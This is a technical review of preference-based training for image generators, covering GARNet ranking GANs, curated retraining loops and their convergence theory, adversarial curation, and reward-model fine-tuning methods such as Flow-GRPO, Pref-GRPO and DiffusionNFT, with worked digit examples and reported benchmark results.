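Few users would rank a sample from every class. GARNet accepts shorter lists, but the target shares then belong to positions in the list, not to classes. If a user prefers a seven to a nine and $d$ is 5, the seven gets the 99% share that a zero would get in a full list. The weights in the table are therefore not exact for shorter lists.

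Yao and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the ListNet loss can still recover the complete order if there are enough lists and they cover the range of preferences evenly. Recovering the order supports the weaker claim that higher-ranked classes should get larger shares. The digit experiment described earlier, with lists of two to ten images, was consistent with this.

In practice, the designer does not need to choose the theory's intervals for properties that come in degrees, such as how much a face smiles. The face and shoe experiments used only pairs, the shortest possible lists, so the exact weights do not apply to them.

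### Results on digits

For the main comparison, Yao and colleagues set $d$ to 5 to get as many zeros as possible, and measured the average value of 50,000 generated digits.

| Method | Mean digit |
|---|---|
| Training data | 4.45 |
| GAN trained on all the data | 4.49 |
| GAN with a separate ranker | 4.63 |
| GAN trained on the first image of each list | 0.75 |
| GAN trained on the 10% a ranker scored highest | 0.15 |
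| Feedback GAN | 0.00 |
| GARNet | 0.00 |

A mean that rounds to 0.00 implies that at least 99.5% of the images were classified as zeros. Feedback GAN achieved this by generating the same zero repeatedly, while GARNet's zeros varied.

The separate ranker fails because, as explained earlier, the discriminator works against it. The two-network design comes from *Ranking CGANs* (Saquil, Kim and Hall, 2018), which uses it to learn an attribute from comparisons so that a user can control how strongly the attribute appears in generated images. The design's failure here does not mean that it fails at that different task.

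Training on the first image of each list works poorly because the best image in a short list may be a two or a three. Selecting images with a ranker works better, but the ranker makes mistakes, and a strict cutoff leaves few images to train on.

The journal article and Yao's thesis report these same results, but the article gives list lengths of seven to ten and the thesis gives two to ten. If the digits are random and all lengths are equally common, the smallest digit in a list averages about 0.2 for lengths of seven to ten and 0.9 for two to ten. The 0.75 in the table is closer to 0.9. GARNet's 0.00 fits the longer lists better, since its output still contained 1s with the wider range. The methods may therefore have been trained on different lists.

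The experiment also drew five million lists, 50 at each of 100,000 training steps, though lists may have repeated. All of them came from class labels, and the experiment does not show how few would be enough. Yao and colleagues did not include DiCGAN in the comparison, so it does not show which method makes better use of the same number of answers.

### Results on faces and shoes

The face experiment used 13,143 celebrity photographs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection. Ranking networks produced the scores. A higher score means more of the attribute, but the scale has no fixed unit. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the mean score, then the FID.

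| Attribute | Real images, score | GAN trained on winners of pairs | GAN trained on the top half | GARNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.59 | 1.41 / 47.55 | 1.14 / 37.40 | 2.29 / 22.22 |
| Comfortable | −5.06 | −2.66 / 49.20 | −0.91 / 77.99 | −0.90 / 39.16 |
| Open | −0.36 | 0.93 / 63.92 | 0.99 / 112.93 | 3.75 / 46.78 |
| Sporty | 4.09 | 5.28 / 41.02 | 4.48 / 84.59 | 7.07 / 32.87 |

GARNet has the lowest FID and the highest mean score on all four attributes, although on comfort its mean score is only 0.01 higher than that from training on the top half. For faces, Yao and colleagues calculated FID against the highest-ranked real photographs, so a lower value can reflect bigger smiles as well as sharper images.

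Training the rival GAN on only the top half of the photographs also limits its score. Even if it copied that half perfectly, it would score no higher than the half's average, while GARNet's spacing directs it toward the top of the range. A stricter cutoff would make the scores more comparable but leave fewer photographs for training.

More than 95% of GARNet's faces had smile scores matching those of the top half of real photographs. For comfortable shoes, the figure was over 75%. By comparison, the winner of a random pair falls in the top half 75% of the time.

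Some generated faces scored higher than any real face in the collection. Yao and colleagues see this as a sign that GARNet can go beyond the existing data. However, a generator that matched the theorem's target would reproduce a mixture of real classes and not exceed their highest score. The higher scores could come from bigger smiles or from features that the scoring network wrongly scores as smiles.

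### Several attributes and opposed tastes

The basic method assumes that everyone's lists come from one true ranking. To handle several attributes, Yao and colleagues have the ranker score each one separately, and they add up the losses. Each loss is an average over that attribute's lists, so an attribute with many comparisons does not automatically outweigh one with few. This version produced the compromise between open and comfortable shoes described earlier.

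When two groups of users have directly opposed tastes, a conditional version gives both networks a label for the target attribute. In Yao's thesis, shoes generated with the "open" label had an average openness score of 4.33, and those with the "not open" label averaged −15.07, compared with −0.36 for real shoes. One generator can therefore serve both groups. When one group clearly dominates, Yao and colleagues suggest treating the other lists as noise and using a ranking method that tolerates errors, but they did not test this. They also leave unresolved the case where the groups are balanced and nobody recorded who made each list.

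### Ranking games with diffusion models

Preference-trained diffusion models can also generate lower-ranked classes, because a tilted distribution with a moderate $\beta$ still gives those classes some probability. In conference slides, Yao and colleagues overstate the contrast with GARNet's graded mixtures by describing these models as converging to the top-ranked data.

A similar game can train diffusion models. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen et al., 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, against a reward model that can change during training. Whenever generated images score higher on average than a set of reference images, the method retrains the reward model to score the reference images higher. This addresses reward hacking, because the reward model learns to give low scores to images that exploit its flaws. Human evaluators preferred the results 70% of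 the time over those of a similar method with a fixed reward model. The reference images came from another image generator, so the game steered the model toward that generator's style rather than any individual user's taste.

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* avoids training two networks against each other, which it describes as unstable and laborious to tune. It defines an image's reward by how much better the network being trained removes noise from the image than the reference model does, so the same network serves as both reward model and generator. Training lowers the network's error on images the user likes and, on samples generated by a recent copy of the network, moves its predictions away from the copy's. Once the reward for the liked images exceeds the reward for the copy's samples by a set margin, the loss no longer changes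 the network. The designer still has to decide how often to update the copy, because updating too often leaves the network little time to learn the difference between the two sets of images, and updating too rarely lets it overfit to old samples.

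## Retraining on the outputs people choose

In curated retraining, the current model generates samples, people choose the ones they like, and the designer trains the next model on the chosen samples with its usual loss. The method needs no second network, and the same steps work for GANs, diffusion models and flow models.

This also happens without anyone planning it. Midjourney users can choose one of their four images to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens to a model when the process repeats. DiCGAN's data replacement is the same kind of loop, though its critic steers the model.

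### What one round does

Each round has three steps:

1. Draw $K$ samples, $x_1$ to $x_K$, from the current model $p_t$.
2. Have a user choose one of them. The Bradley-Terry model, extended to $K$ options, gives the probability of choosing $x_k$ as

$$P(x_k \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}.$$

3. Repeat the first two steps to collect many choices, then fit the next model, $p_{t+1}$, to them by maximum likelihood.

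If the fit is perfect, $p_{t+1}$ is the distribution of the chosen samples. A sample can appear in any of the $K$ positions, and its chance of winning depends on its competitors, so

$$p_{t+1}(x) = K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{r(x_2)-r(x)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)-r(x)}}\right],$$

where the average is over competitors drawn from $p_t$. The factor multiplying $p_t(x)$ is always below $K$, so with pairs no sample can more than double its probability in one round.

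When $K$ is large, the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$ under the current model, divided by $e^{r(x)}$. The $K$s cancel, leaving

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round multiplies the density by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales it. After $t$ rounds the density is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, which is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1/t$. Five rounds therefore give the same result as maximising reward with a KL penalty of strength 0.2, without fitting a reward or calculating a divergence. Stopping early keeps the model closer to $p_0$.

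### Where the loop ends

Let $r_*$ be the highest reward among the samples the initial model can produce. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the initial model gives positive probability to the samples with reward $r_*$, the loop converges to the initial distribution restricted to those samples. For a user who likes all zeros equally and more than any other digit, this limit is $p_d$, the distribution of zeros in the data.

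The proof relies on samples with the same reward always getting the same multiplier, so the proportions among the top samples never change and only their total share grows. The KL divergence from the restricted distribution to the current model is the negative logarithm of that share, so it falls from 2.31 nats to zero as the share of zeros rises from 9.9% to 100%.

Differences in reward drive the growth. For large $K$, the update gives

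$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Ferbach and colleagues show that, for any $K$, the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]/e^{r_*}$. Since this average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, the gains over all rounds have a finite sum, and the variance must shrink to zero.

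Zero variance in reward still allows variety among equally good samples, but small differences in reward compound over rounds. If tidy zeros have a reward 0.1 higher than untidy ones, ten rounds with large $K$ multiply the ratio of tidy to untidy by 2.7, and 50 rounds multiply it by 148. Without exact ties, the model keeps narrowing toward the best sample, as a tilt does when $\beta$ shrinks. The theory also assumes unlimited samples, but with a finite number, a rare kind of zero can disappear by chance.

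### The digits, round by round

Suppose the user sees two digits at a time and always picks a zero if there is one. If the share of zeros is $s$, the user picks another digit only when both digits are nonzero, which has probability $(1-s)^2$, so the next share of zeros is $1-(1-s)^2$. The table compares this user with one whose reward for zeros is 1 higher than for other digits, and who therefore picks the zero from a pair with one zero 73% of the time.

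| Round | Always picks a zero, $K=2$ | Reward gap of 1, $K=2$ | Reward gap of 1, large $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 19.6% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 26.9% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 81.1% | 36.0% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 96.4% | 46.6% | 94.2% |

The $\beta = 1/t$ rule describes only the last column. With pairs, the less consistent user reaches just under half zeros after five rounds, so someone using pairwise comparisons should expect to need many more rounds than the rule predicts. Showing more digits at once reduces the number of rounds needed. For the user who always picks a zero, one round with four candidates raises the share of zeros as much as two rounds with pairs.

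Every round needs new choices. If the designer wants 2,500 chosen digits per round, five rounds take 12,500 choices, or about 10 to 17 hours at three to five seconds each.

### Mixing real data back in

The designer can slow the drift by training each new model partly on the original data. If a fraction $c$ of the training data consists of chosen samples, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-c)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + c\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x),$$

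where $H_t(x)$ is the multiplier from the previous formulas. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ then stays above its starting value, and that if $c$ is below $1/K$, no sample ever becomes more than $(1-c)/(1-cK)$ times as likely as under the reference. With pairs and one third chosen data, this limit is 2. The KL divergence from the reference is then at most 0.69 nats, and zeros can never exceed 19.8%.

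For the user who always picks a zero from a pair, we can calculate where the share of zeros settles:

| Chosen samples in the training data | Final share of zeros |
|---|---|
| One third | 16.9% |
| Half | 31.5% |
| Two thirds | 58.5% |
| 90% | 90.1% |
| All | 100% |

Mixing in real data therefore lets the designer choose the share at which the preferred outputs level off, but a modest amount removes much of the steering. When half the training data is real, zeros stay below a third of the outputs no matter how many times the model is retrained.

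Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that the mixed loop converges to a single distribution from any starting point, again if $c$ is below $1/K$. With four candidates, at least three quarters of the data must be real. They leave open what happens above that limit for finite $K$. For very large $K$, they find that the loop can converge for any $c$ below 1 if the top reward level has positive probability under the reference. The limit is

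$$p^*(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{1-c}{1-c\,e^{r(x)}/m},$$

where $m$ is the average of $e^{r}$ under $p^*$ itself. This differs from the exponential tilt. With a reward gap of 1 and half real data, zeros settle at 34%.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes. They pretrained a flow model on the 50,000 training images. In each round they generated 50,000 images with the model and used simulated choices to select 2,500 of them. They computed the rewards with an image classifier that had 92.39% accuracy.

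In one experiment, the reward was five times a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds of training only on chosen images, the average reward rose steadily and the model collapsed to generating airplanes.

Another experiment used the classifier's confidence in its top prediction as the reward. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares drifted further apart with every round. A user who always chose the most legible image of a digit could unintentionally change the mix of digits in the same way.

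When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with one third chosen images and two thirds real ones, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. If each choice was among 20 separate images, as the numbers above suggest, the theorems apply only when less than 5% of the data is chosen, so the loop can be stable well above that limit.

FID rose sharply in the two experiments without real data, mostly because the proportion of images in each class had changed. Precision, which measures how many generated images resemble real ones, increased in all three experiments. The collapse was therefore mainly a loss of variety, not image quality.

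### Choices made to mislead

Some of the people choosing may want to sabotage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Suppose a fraction $\phi$ of choices follow a hostile reward $\tilde r$. For large $K$, their update changes the average of $e^{r}$ in one round by

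$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

If the hostile reward is positively correlated with the real one, the model still improves. A negative correlation slows the improvement and can reverse it.

Crude sabotage is fairly ineffective. If a fifth of the choices in the digit example came from people who always avoided zeros, five rounds of pairs would still raise the share of zeros to 62%, compared with 96% without those people.

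Wei and Zhang's attack did more damage than random flipping because it selected which comparisons to falsify. On CIFAR-10, the simulated users preferred classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. The attack flipped the 20% of comparisons that would do most to turn the learned reward against the users' real one. A reward network trained on the altered comparisons then selected half of every 50,000 generated images for retraining. After repeated rounds, the model produced mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least preferred classes. Flipping 20% at random left a reasonable share of airplanes and cars, though results varied between runs.

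One round of retraining under attack roughly cancelled the users' preference, and further rounds did much more harm. On a scale where equal class shares would average 5.5, the average reward after one round was 6.36 with honest comparisons and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the five attacks tested.

Mixing in real data moved the class shares back toward those in the dataset, but not toward what the users wanted. This effect limits how far either attackers or honest users can steer the model.

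### Users with different tastes

Honest users can also disagree. Zhao and colleagues represent this by adding a random amount to each candidate's reward. Without real data, the loop still converges to only the top samples, which are now those with the highest average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ across people. Samples outside this group disappear, even if a minority likes them best.

They also prove that a small error in the rewards can change this end point. If ones scored 0.01 below zeros, an error of 0.02 could make the loop end with only ones, though it would take hundreds of rounds. With enough real data, small errors have small effects. When people choose between two outputs at a time and three quarters of the training data is real, an error of up to 0.1 in the rewards moves at most 2.5% of the probability.

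Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Zhao and colleagues draw the random amount separately for each candidate, as if a different person scored every image. Falahati and colleagues have one person compare all the candidates. With probability $q$ that person's reward is $r_1$, and otherwise it is $r_2$. For large $K$ the update is

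$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right].$$

As one group's favourites become common, the average in that group's denominator grows, so its choices increase their share less. The other group's choices still strongly increase the share of its own rare favourites. If each group strongly dislikes what the other prefers, the loop settles on a mixture with shares close to $q$ and $1-q$. When $q$ is 0.6 and each group scores the other's favourites 3 lower than its own, the first group's share provably lies between about 58% and 63%.

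This protection works only if users see more than two candidates at a time. Suppose, as before, that 60% of users always choose a zero when one is shown and 40% always choose another digit. With two candidates, zeros eventually take over completely, because a zero beats any other digit 60% of the time. With three candidates, zeros settle at 80% of outputs, and with four at 68%.

### Models that train on one another

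Images from one model often end up in another model's training data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two diffusion models on CIFAR-10. One model's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool colours. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half chosen, and some of the chosen images came from the other model. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 more chosen images per round, raising its chosen share to 60%.

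The extra choices made the warm model's images warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool model. In a setting where that share was larger, they made its images less warm. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither produced many images its users liked, and extra choices made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues argue that choices that push a model in the right direction can still backfire, because a second model's response can reverse the effect. They illustrate this with two linear models in which a push toward higher reward ends up lowering the reward. But repeated retraining would never settle at the end point they calculate, because one of the system's eigenvalues is about −1.64, which makes any deviation switch sign and grow by 64% each round. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that the problem can arise in practice.

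### Preferences that follow the model

People's tastes may also shift toward what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a user's taste as a list of weights on image features. After each round, the weights move a little toward the average features of the model's output. If retraining uses no real data, any single kind of image whose features differ from those of every other kind can be a stable end point, and one with a large enough early advantage takes over.

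In a CIFAR-10 test, the model generated 10,000 images per round and trained on 5,000 chosen from them. When the simulated user initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. The user's preference weights moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so about 82% of the original preference remained at the end. A fixed preference would probably have produced much the same result.

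With 90% real data, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever one the user first preferred. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to the same end point regardless of the user's initial preference, but at this experiment's settings, their proof would require so much real data that only about one image in ten billion could be a chosen one.

They also show that the choice of real images matters as much as the number. For a user who preferred airplanes, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to remain at least 8% of the output. When half the training set was real images, divided equally among the classes, these four each made up only 5.9% to 7.7%. Weighting the real images toward the classes at risk kept the four between 8.4% and 11.3%, even though real images were only a third of the training set.

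## Fitting a reward model and fine-tuning against it

Curated retraining needs new human choices in every round. The designer can instead train a network as a reward model on one set of comparisons, then use it to score as many generated samples as training requires. Fine-tuning trains the generator to produce samples with higher scores, while a KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. Ideally, this produces the tilted distribution.

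### Fitting the reward

The designer trains the network to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x_w)-r(x_l))$, where $x_w$ is the preferred sample in a pair and $x_l$ is the other. The designer holds out some pairs and usually stops training when the loss on them stops falling. The digit user never errs, so the loss on these pairs may keep falling indefinitely, and the designer also has to limit the training time or the size of the rewards.

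A reward model for text-to-image generation takes both the image and its prompt as input. Early ones adapted CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Many later ones add an output layer to a vision-language model. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead asks such a model whether one image is better than another, and uses the probability it gives to the word "yes" as the reward. Across versions with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters, larger reward models led to better images and kept the rewards more varied late in training, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence against reward hacking. That evidence is indirect, because rewards can vary between prompts even if the generator produces nearly the same image every time for each prompt.

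### Reinforcement learning over denoising steps

In a GAN, the reward's gradient can pass straight back through the generator. In a diffusion model it would have to pass back through every denoising step, and the probability of a finished image is expensive to calculate. In 2023, Black, Janner and colleagues avoided both problems with DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a separate decision. The network predicts an average next image and the sampler adds Gaussian noise, so the probability of each step has a simple formula:

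$$p_\theta(x_{\text{next}}\mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\; s_t^2 I\big).$$

Training makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. This policy gradient method needs only a score for each finished image, so the reward can come from a program or a person as well as a neural network. DPOK, from the same year, added a KL penalty.

Flow models need a further change, because their usual sampler adds no noise after the starting point and each step has only one possible outcome. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced it with a random sampler. Let $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ be a mixture of an image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$, and let $v$ be the network's prediction of $x_1-x_0$. The new sampler runs from $t=1$ to $t=0$ and follows

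$$dx_t = \Big[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is fresh random noise. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of $x_1$, the noise in the mixture. Each step therefore removes slightly more noise than the usual sampler would and adds new noise to make up for it. In theory, the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same.

Flow-GRPO then repeats four steps:

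1. Generate a group of $G$ images from the same prompt and store every denoising step.
2. Score the finished images and calculate each one's group-relative advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

3. Raise the probability of every step that led to an image with a positive advantage, and lower it for a negative one. Clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability by more than a set fraction in one round.
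4. Subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one step this is $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/(2s_t^2)$.

Suppose a group contains a zero with reward 2.0 and three other digits with reward 0.5. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.65, so the zero has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training makes the zero more likely without needing a separate network to estimate the expected reward.

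Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards from the training signal. In an idealised case with large groups, a $\beta$ of 1 and a penalty on the finished images alone, the share of zeros starts at 9.9% and settles at about 45%, whether zeros score 1.5 or 3 higher than other digits. The tilted distribution would contain 33% zeros with a gap of 1.5 and 69% with a gap of 3. The tilt formula therefore does not give the final share when training uses group-relative advantages.

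Liu and colleagues tested three rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image flow model. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. The second measures whether the image contains the requested text. The third, PickScore, is a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They measured image quality with a separate network, DeQA.

| Training | Score on the trained task | Image quality (DeQA) |
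|---|---|---|
| None | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 |
| GenEval, with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 |
| Text, with KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 |
| PickScore, no KL penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 |
| PickScore, with KL penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 |

Training with the penalty took longer but reached almost the same reward. Without the penalty, the PickScore run kept its image quality, but different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The GenEval run also generalized beyond its training prompts, which asked for two to four objects. Its accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%.

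Generating images takes much of the compute. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses samples from earlier versions of the generator and corrects for the change in their probabilities. The basic loop also gives every denoising step for an image the same advantage, however little that step contributed. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) instead groups consecutive steps and optimises each group as a unit. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the basic loop as the generic procedure for flow models.

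### Replacing scores with win rates

Group-relative advantages can exaggerate tiny differences. If a group contains four sevens with rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the first gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as in the group with a real zero. The 0.01 difference may only reflect an irregularity in the reward network.

Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and blame it for much of the reward hacking in image generation. When they trained FLUX.1-dev, another text-to-image flow model, on two existing reward models, one made its pictures oversaturated and the other made them unnaturally dark. Pref-GRPO, their pairwise method, therefore replaces each image's score with its win rate within the group:

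$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[x_i\succ x_j].$$

The advantage formula then uses $w_i$ in place of $r_i$. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, and that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one separately.

The second argument is stronger than the first. Any strict ranking of eight images gives win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1, so the advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53 even if the images are almost the same. Win rates therefore limit the effect of a near-tie but do not remove it. They also limit the effect of outliers. With scores instead, one image scoring far above the other seven can get an advantage of 2.65. Even with win rates, a judge that always prefers darker images would still push the generator toward darker images.

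Pref-GRPO still scored 5.84 points higher than the best score-based run on UniGenBench, Wang and colleagues' own test. The largest improvements were in rendering text, from 34.44 to 47.13, and in prompts that require logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. Pref-GRPO also had the highest results on three image-quality measures that none of the runs had trained on. Some of the gain may come from a better judge, though, because Pref-GRPO used UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it answers, while the best score-based run used the plainer UnifiedReward.

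### Passing gradients back through the sampler

If the reward model is a neural network, its gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. Policy gradient methods don't use this gradient, so they find good changes by trial and error. Two methods from 2023 do use it. ReFL, introduced with the ImageReward model, stops at a partly denoised image, estimates the finished image in one step, and passes the gradient back through that estimate. DRaFT, by Clark, Vicol and colleagues, passes the gradient back through the sampler, and a version that needs less computation covers only the last few steps.

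These methods are effective, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, point out two limits. The reward must be differentiable, and memory use and exploding gradients restrict tuning to the late steps, when little noise remains. The second limit is serious for the digit user, because whether the image is a zero or a seven is already determined by then. Tuning the late steps can tidy the strokes but will rarely change the digit.

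### Learning from noised outputs

Zheng and colleagues avoid training on the sampler's steps altogether. Their method, DiffusionNFT, adds noise to finished images and trains the network to predict velocities, as in ordinary flow training. It is called a forward-process method because it works in the direction that adds noise. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate a group of images with any sampler and score them.
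2. Convert each score to a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. Treat $\rho$ as the probability that the image is good.
3. Add noise to the images and train the network $v_\theta$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,\|v_{\text{old}}+b(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})-v\|^2+(1-\rho)\,\|v_{\text{old}}-b(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})-v\|^2\big],$$

where $v$ is the true velocity, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the network that generated the images, and $b$ controls the size of the change.

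4. Move $v_{\text{old}}$ part of the way toward $v_\theta$.

The first term pulls the network toward velocities that produce good images. The second has the sign of the change reversed, so bad images push the network away from themselves. With unlimited data, the best network is

$$v^*=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2}{b}\,a(x_t)\,\big(v_{\text{good}}-v_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $v_{\text{good}}$ is the velocity for good images alone and $a(x_t)$ is the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ came from a good one. Suppose $\rho$ is 1 for zeros and 0 for other digits. At pure noise, $a$ is 0.099. With $b=1$ the velocity should move about 20% of the way toward that of a zeros-only model, and with $b=0.1$ it should move nearly twice the whole distance. This fits what Zheng and colleagues observed: values of $b$ near 1 were stable, while 0.1 raised the reward faster.

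Curated retraining resembles this method without the second term. When Zheng and colleagues removed that term, the reward collapsed almost at once. With the term included, the GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time. The starting score of 0.24 exaggerates the improvement because it was measured without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation. With guidance, the model scored 0.63 before fine-tuning.

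The loss compares the network only with a recent copy of itself, which changes every round, so the loss does not keep the generator near the original model. A designer who wants a fixed balance between reward and distance from that model has to add a penalty or stop early. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that produce an image in very few steps by predicting an average velocity over a long stretch of the path.

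### What the methods share

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that policy gradients and reward gradients are two ways of estimating the same quantity. At each noise level, the tilted distribution has its own ideal denoiser. Let $s(x_t)$ be the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which a diffusion or flow model learns directly or in an equivalent form. The ideal one is

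$$s^*(x_t)=s_{\text{ref}}(x_t)+\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V_t(x_t),$$

where $V_t(x_t)$, the value, measures how much reward to expect if denoising continues from $x_t$. For the digit user it is high for noisy images that are likely to become zeros, and its gradient points toward such images. No one can calculate this gradient exactly for a real generator, so each method substitutes an estimate $\hat\Psi$, already divided by $\beta$. Leaving out the weights for different noise levels, the common loss is

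$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s_\theta-(s_{\text{ref}}+\hat\Psi)\|^2+C\,\|s_\theta-s_{\text{old}}\|^2\big].$$

The first term moves the model toward the tilted distribution, and the second, which some methods omit, keeps each update small.

ReFL and DRaFT estimate $\hat\Psi$ by differentiating the reward. This estimate varies little from sample to sample, but in most practical versions it is badly biased at early, noisy steps, where the finished image is hard to predict in one jump. Policy gradient methods such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO multiply the final reward by the random noise added at a step, average over samples, and divide by the size of that noise. Their estimate is correct on average, but late steps add very little noise, and dividing by a small number magnifies the error. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not reduce exactly to this loss, and methods that train directly on stored pairs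 do not use it.

Lee and colleagues used this account to choose which steps should get more computation. GenEval scores depend mostly on layout, which the early steps determine, so they generated more alternative continuations at those steps. Their model reached 0.97 on GenEval with about a fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, an earlier refinement of Flow-GRPO. That fraction is an estimate because they took TempFlow-GRPO's results from its published graph instead of running it again. A generator that must switch from sevens to zeros would probably also benefit from more emphasis on the early steps.

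| Method, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, with guidance | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 |
| Lee and colleagues' redesign | 0.97 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.98 |

These scores are close to the maximum, but every fine-tuned model in the table was trained on GenEval's own reward, which comes from a detector and fixed rules. The scores show that the second stage works very well when the reward is nearly right. A reward fitted to comparisons is less reliable, and Lee and colleagues say their changes do not eliminate reward hacking.

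### Reward models that keep learning

A frozen reward model's scores are unreliable on images unlike those in its comparisons, so fine-tuning a generator to maximize them can favor images whose scores are too high. A KL penalty limits how far fine-tuning moves the generator, but it doesn't correct the scores. Unlike a frozen reward model, a GAN's critic keeps training against the current generator, so if an unrealistic image scores well, later updates to the critic lower its score.

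Mao and colleagues brought this feature to reward models in Adv-GRPO, the ranking game described earlier. They used Flow-GRPO's procedure to train the generator to raise PickScore, with 16 generated images per prompt and eight reference images from Qwen-Image. They updated the last two layers of PickScore's image network whenever the generated images outscored the references, using a GAN discriminator's loss with the references as the real images.

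Adv-GRPO raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82. Yet human evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time for image quality. This is good evidence that the fixed reward had stopped tracking quality.

Mao and colleagues also report an 85.3% win rate for aesthetics when the task was rendering text. The text reward comes from fixed rules that cannot be retrained, so they added a measure of similarity to the reference images. An adversarially trained reward therefore does not explain the result.

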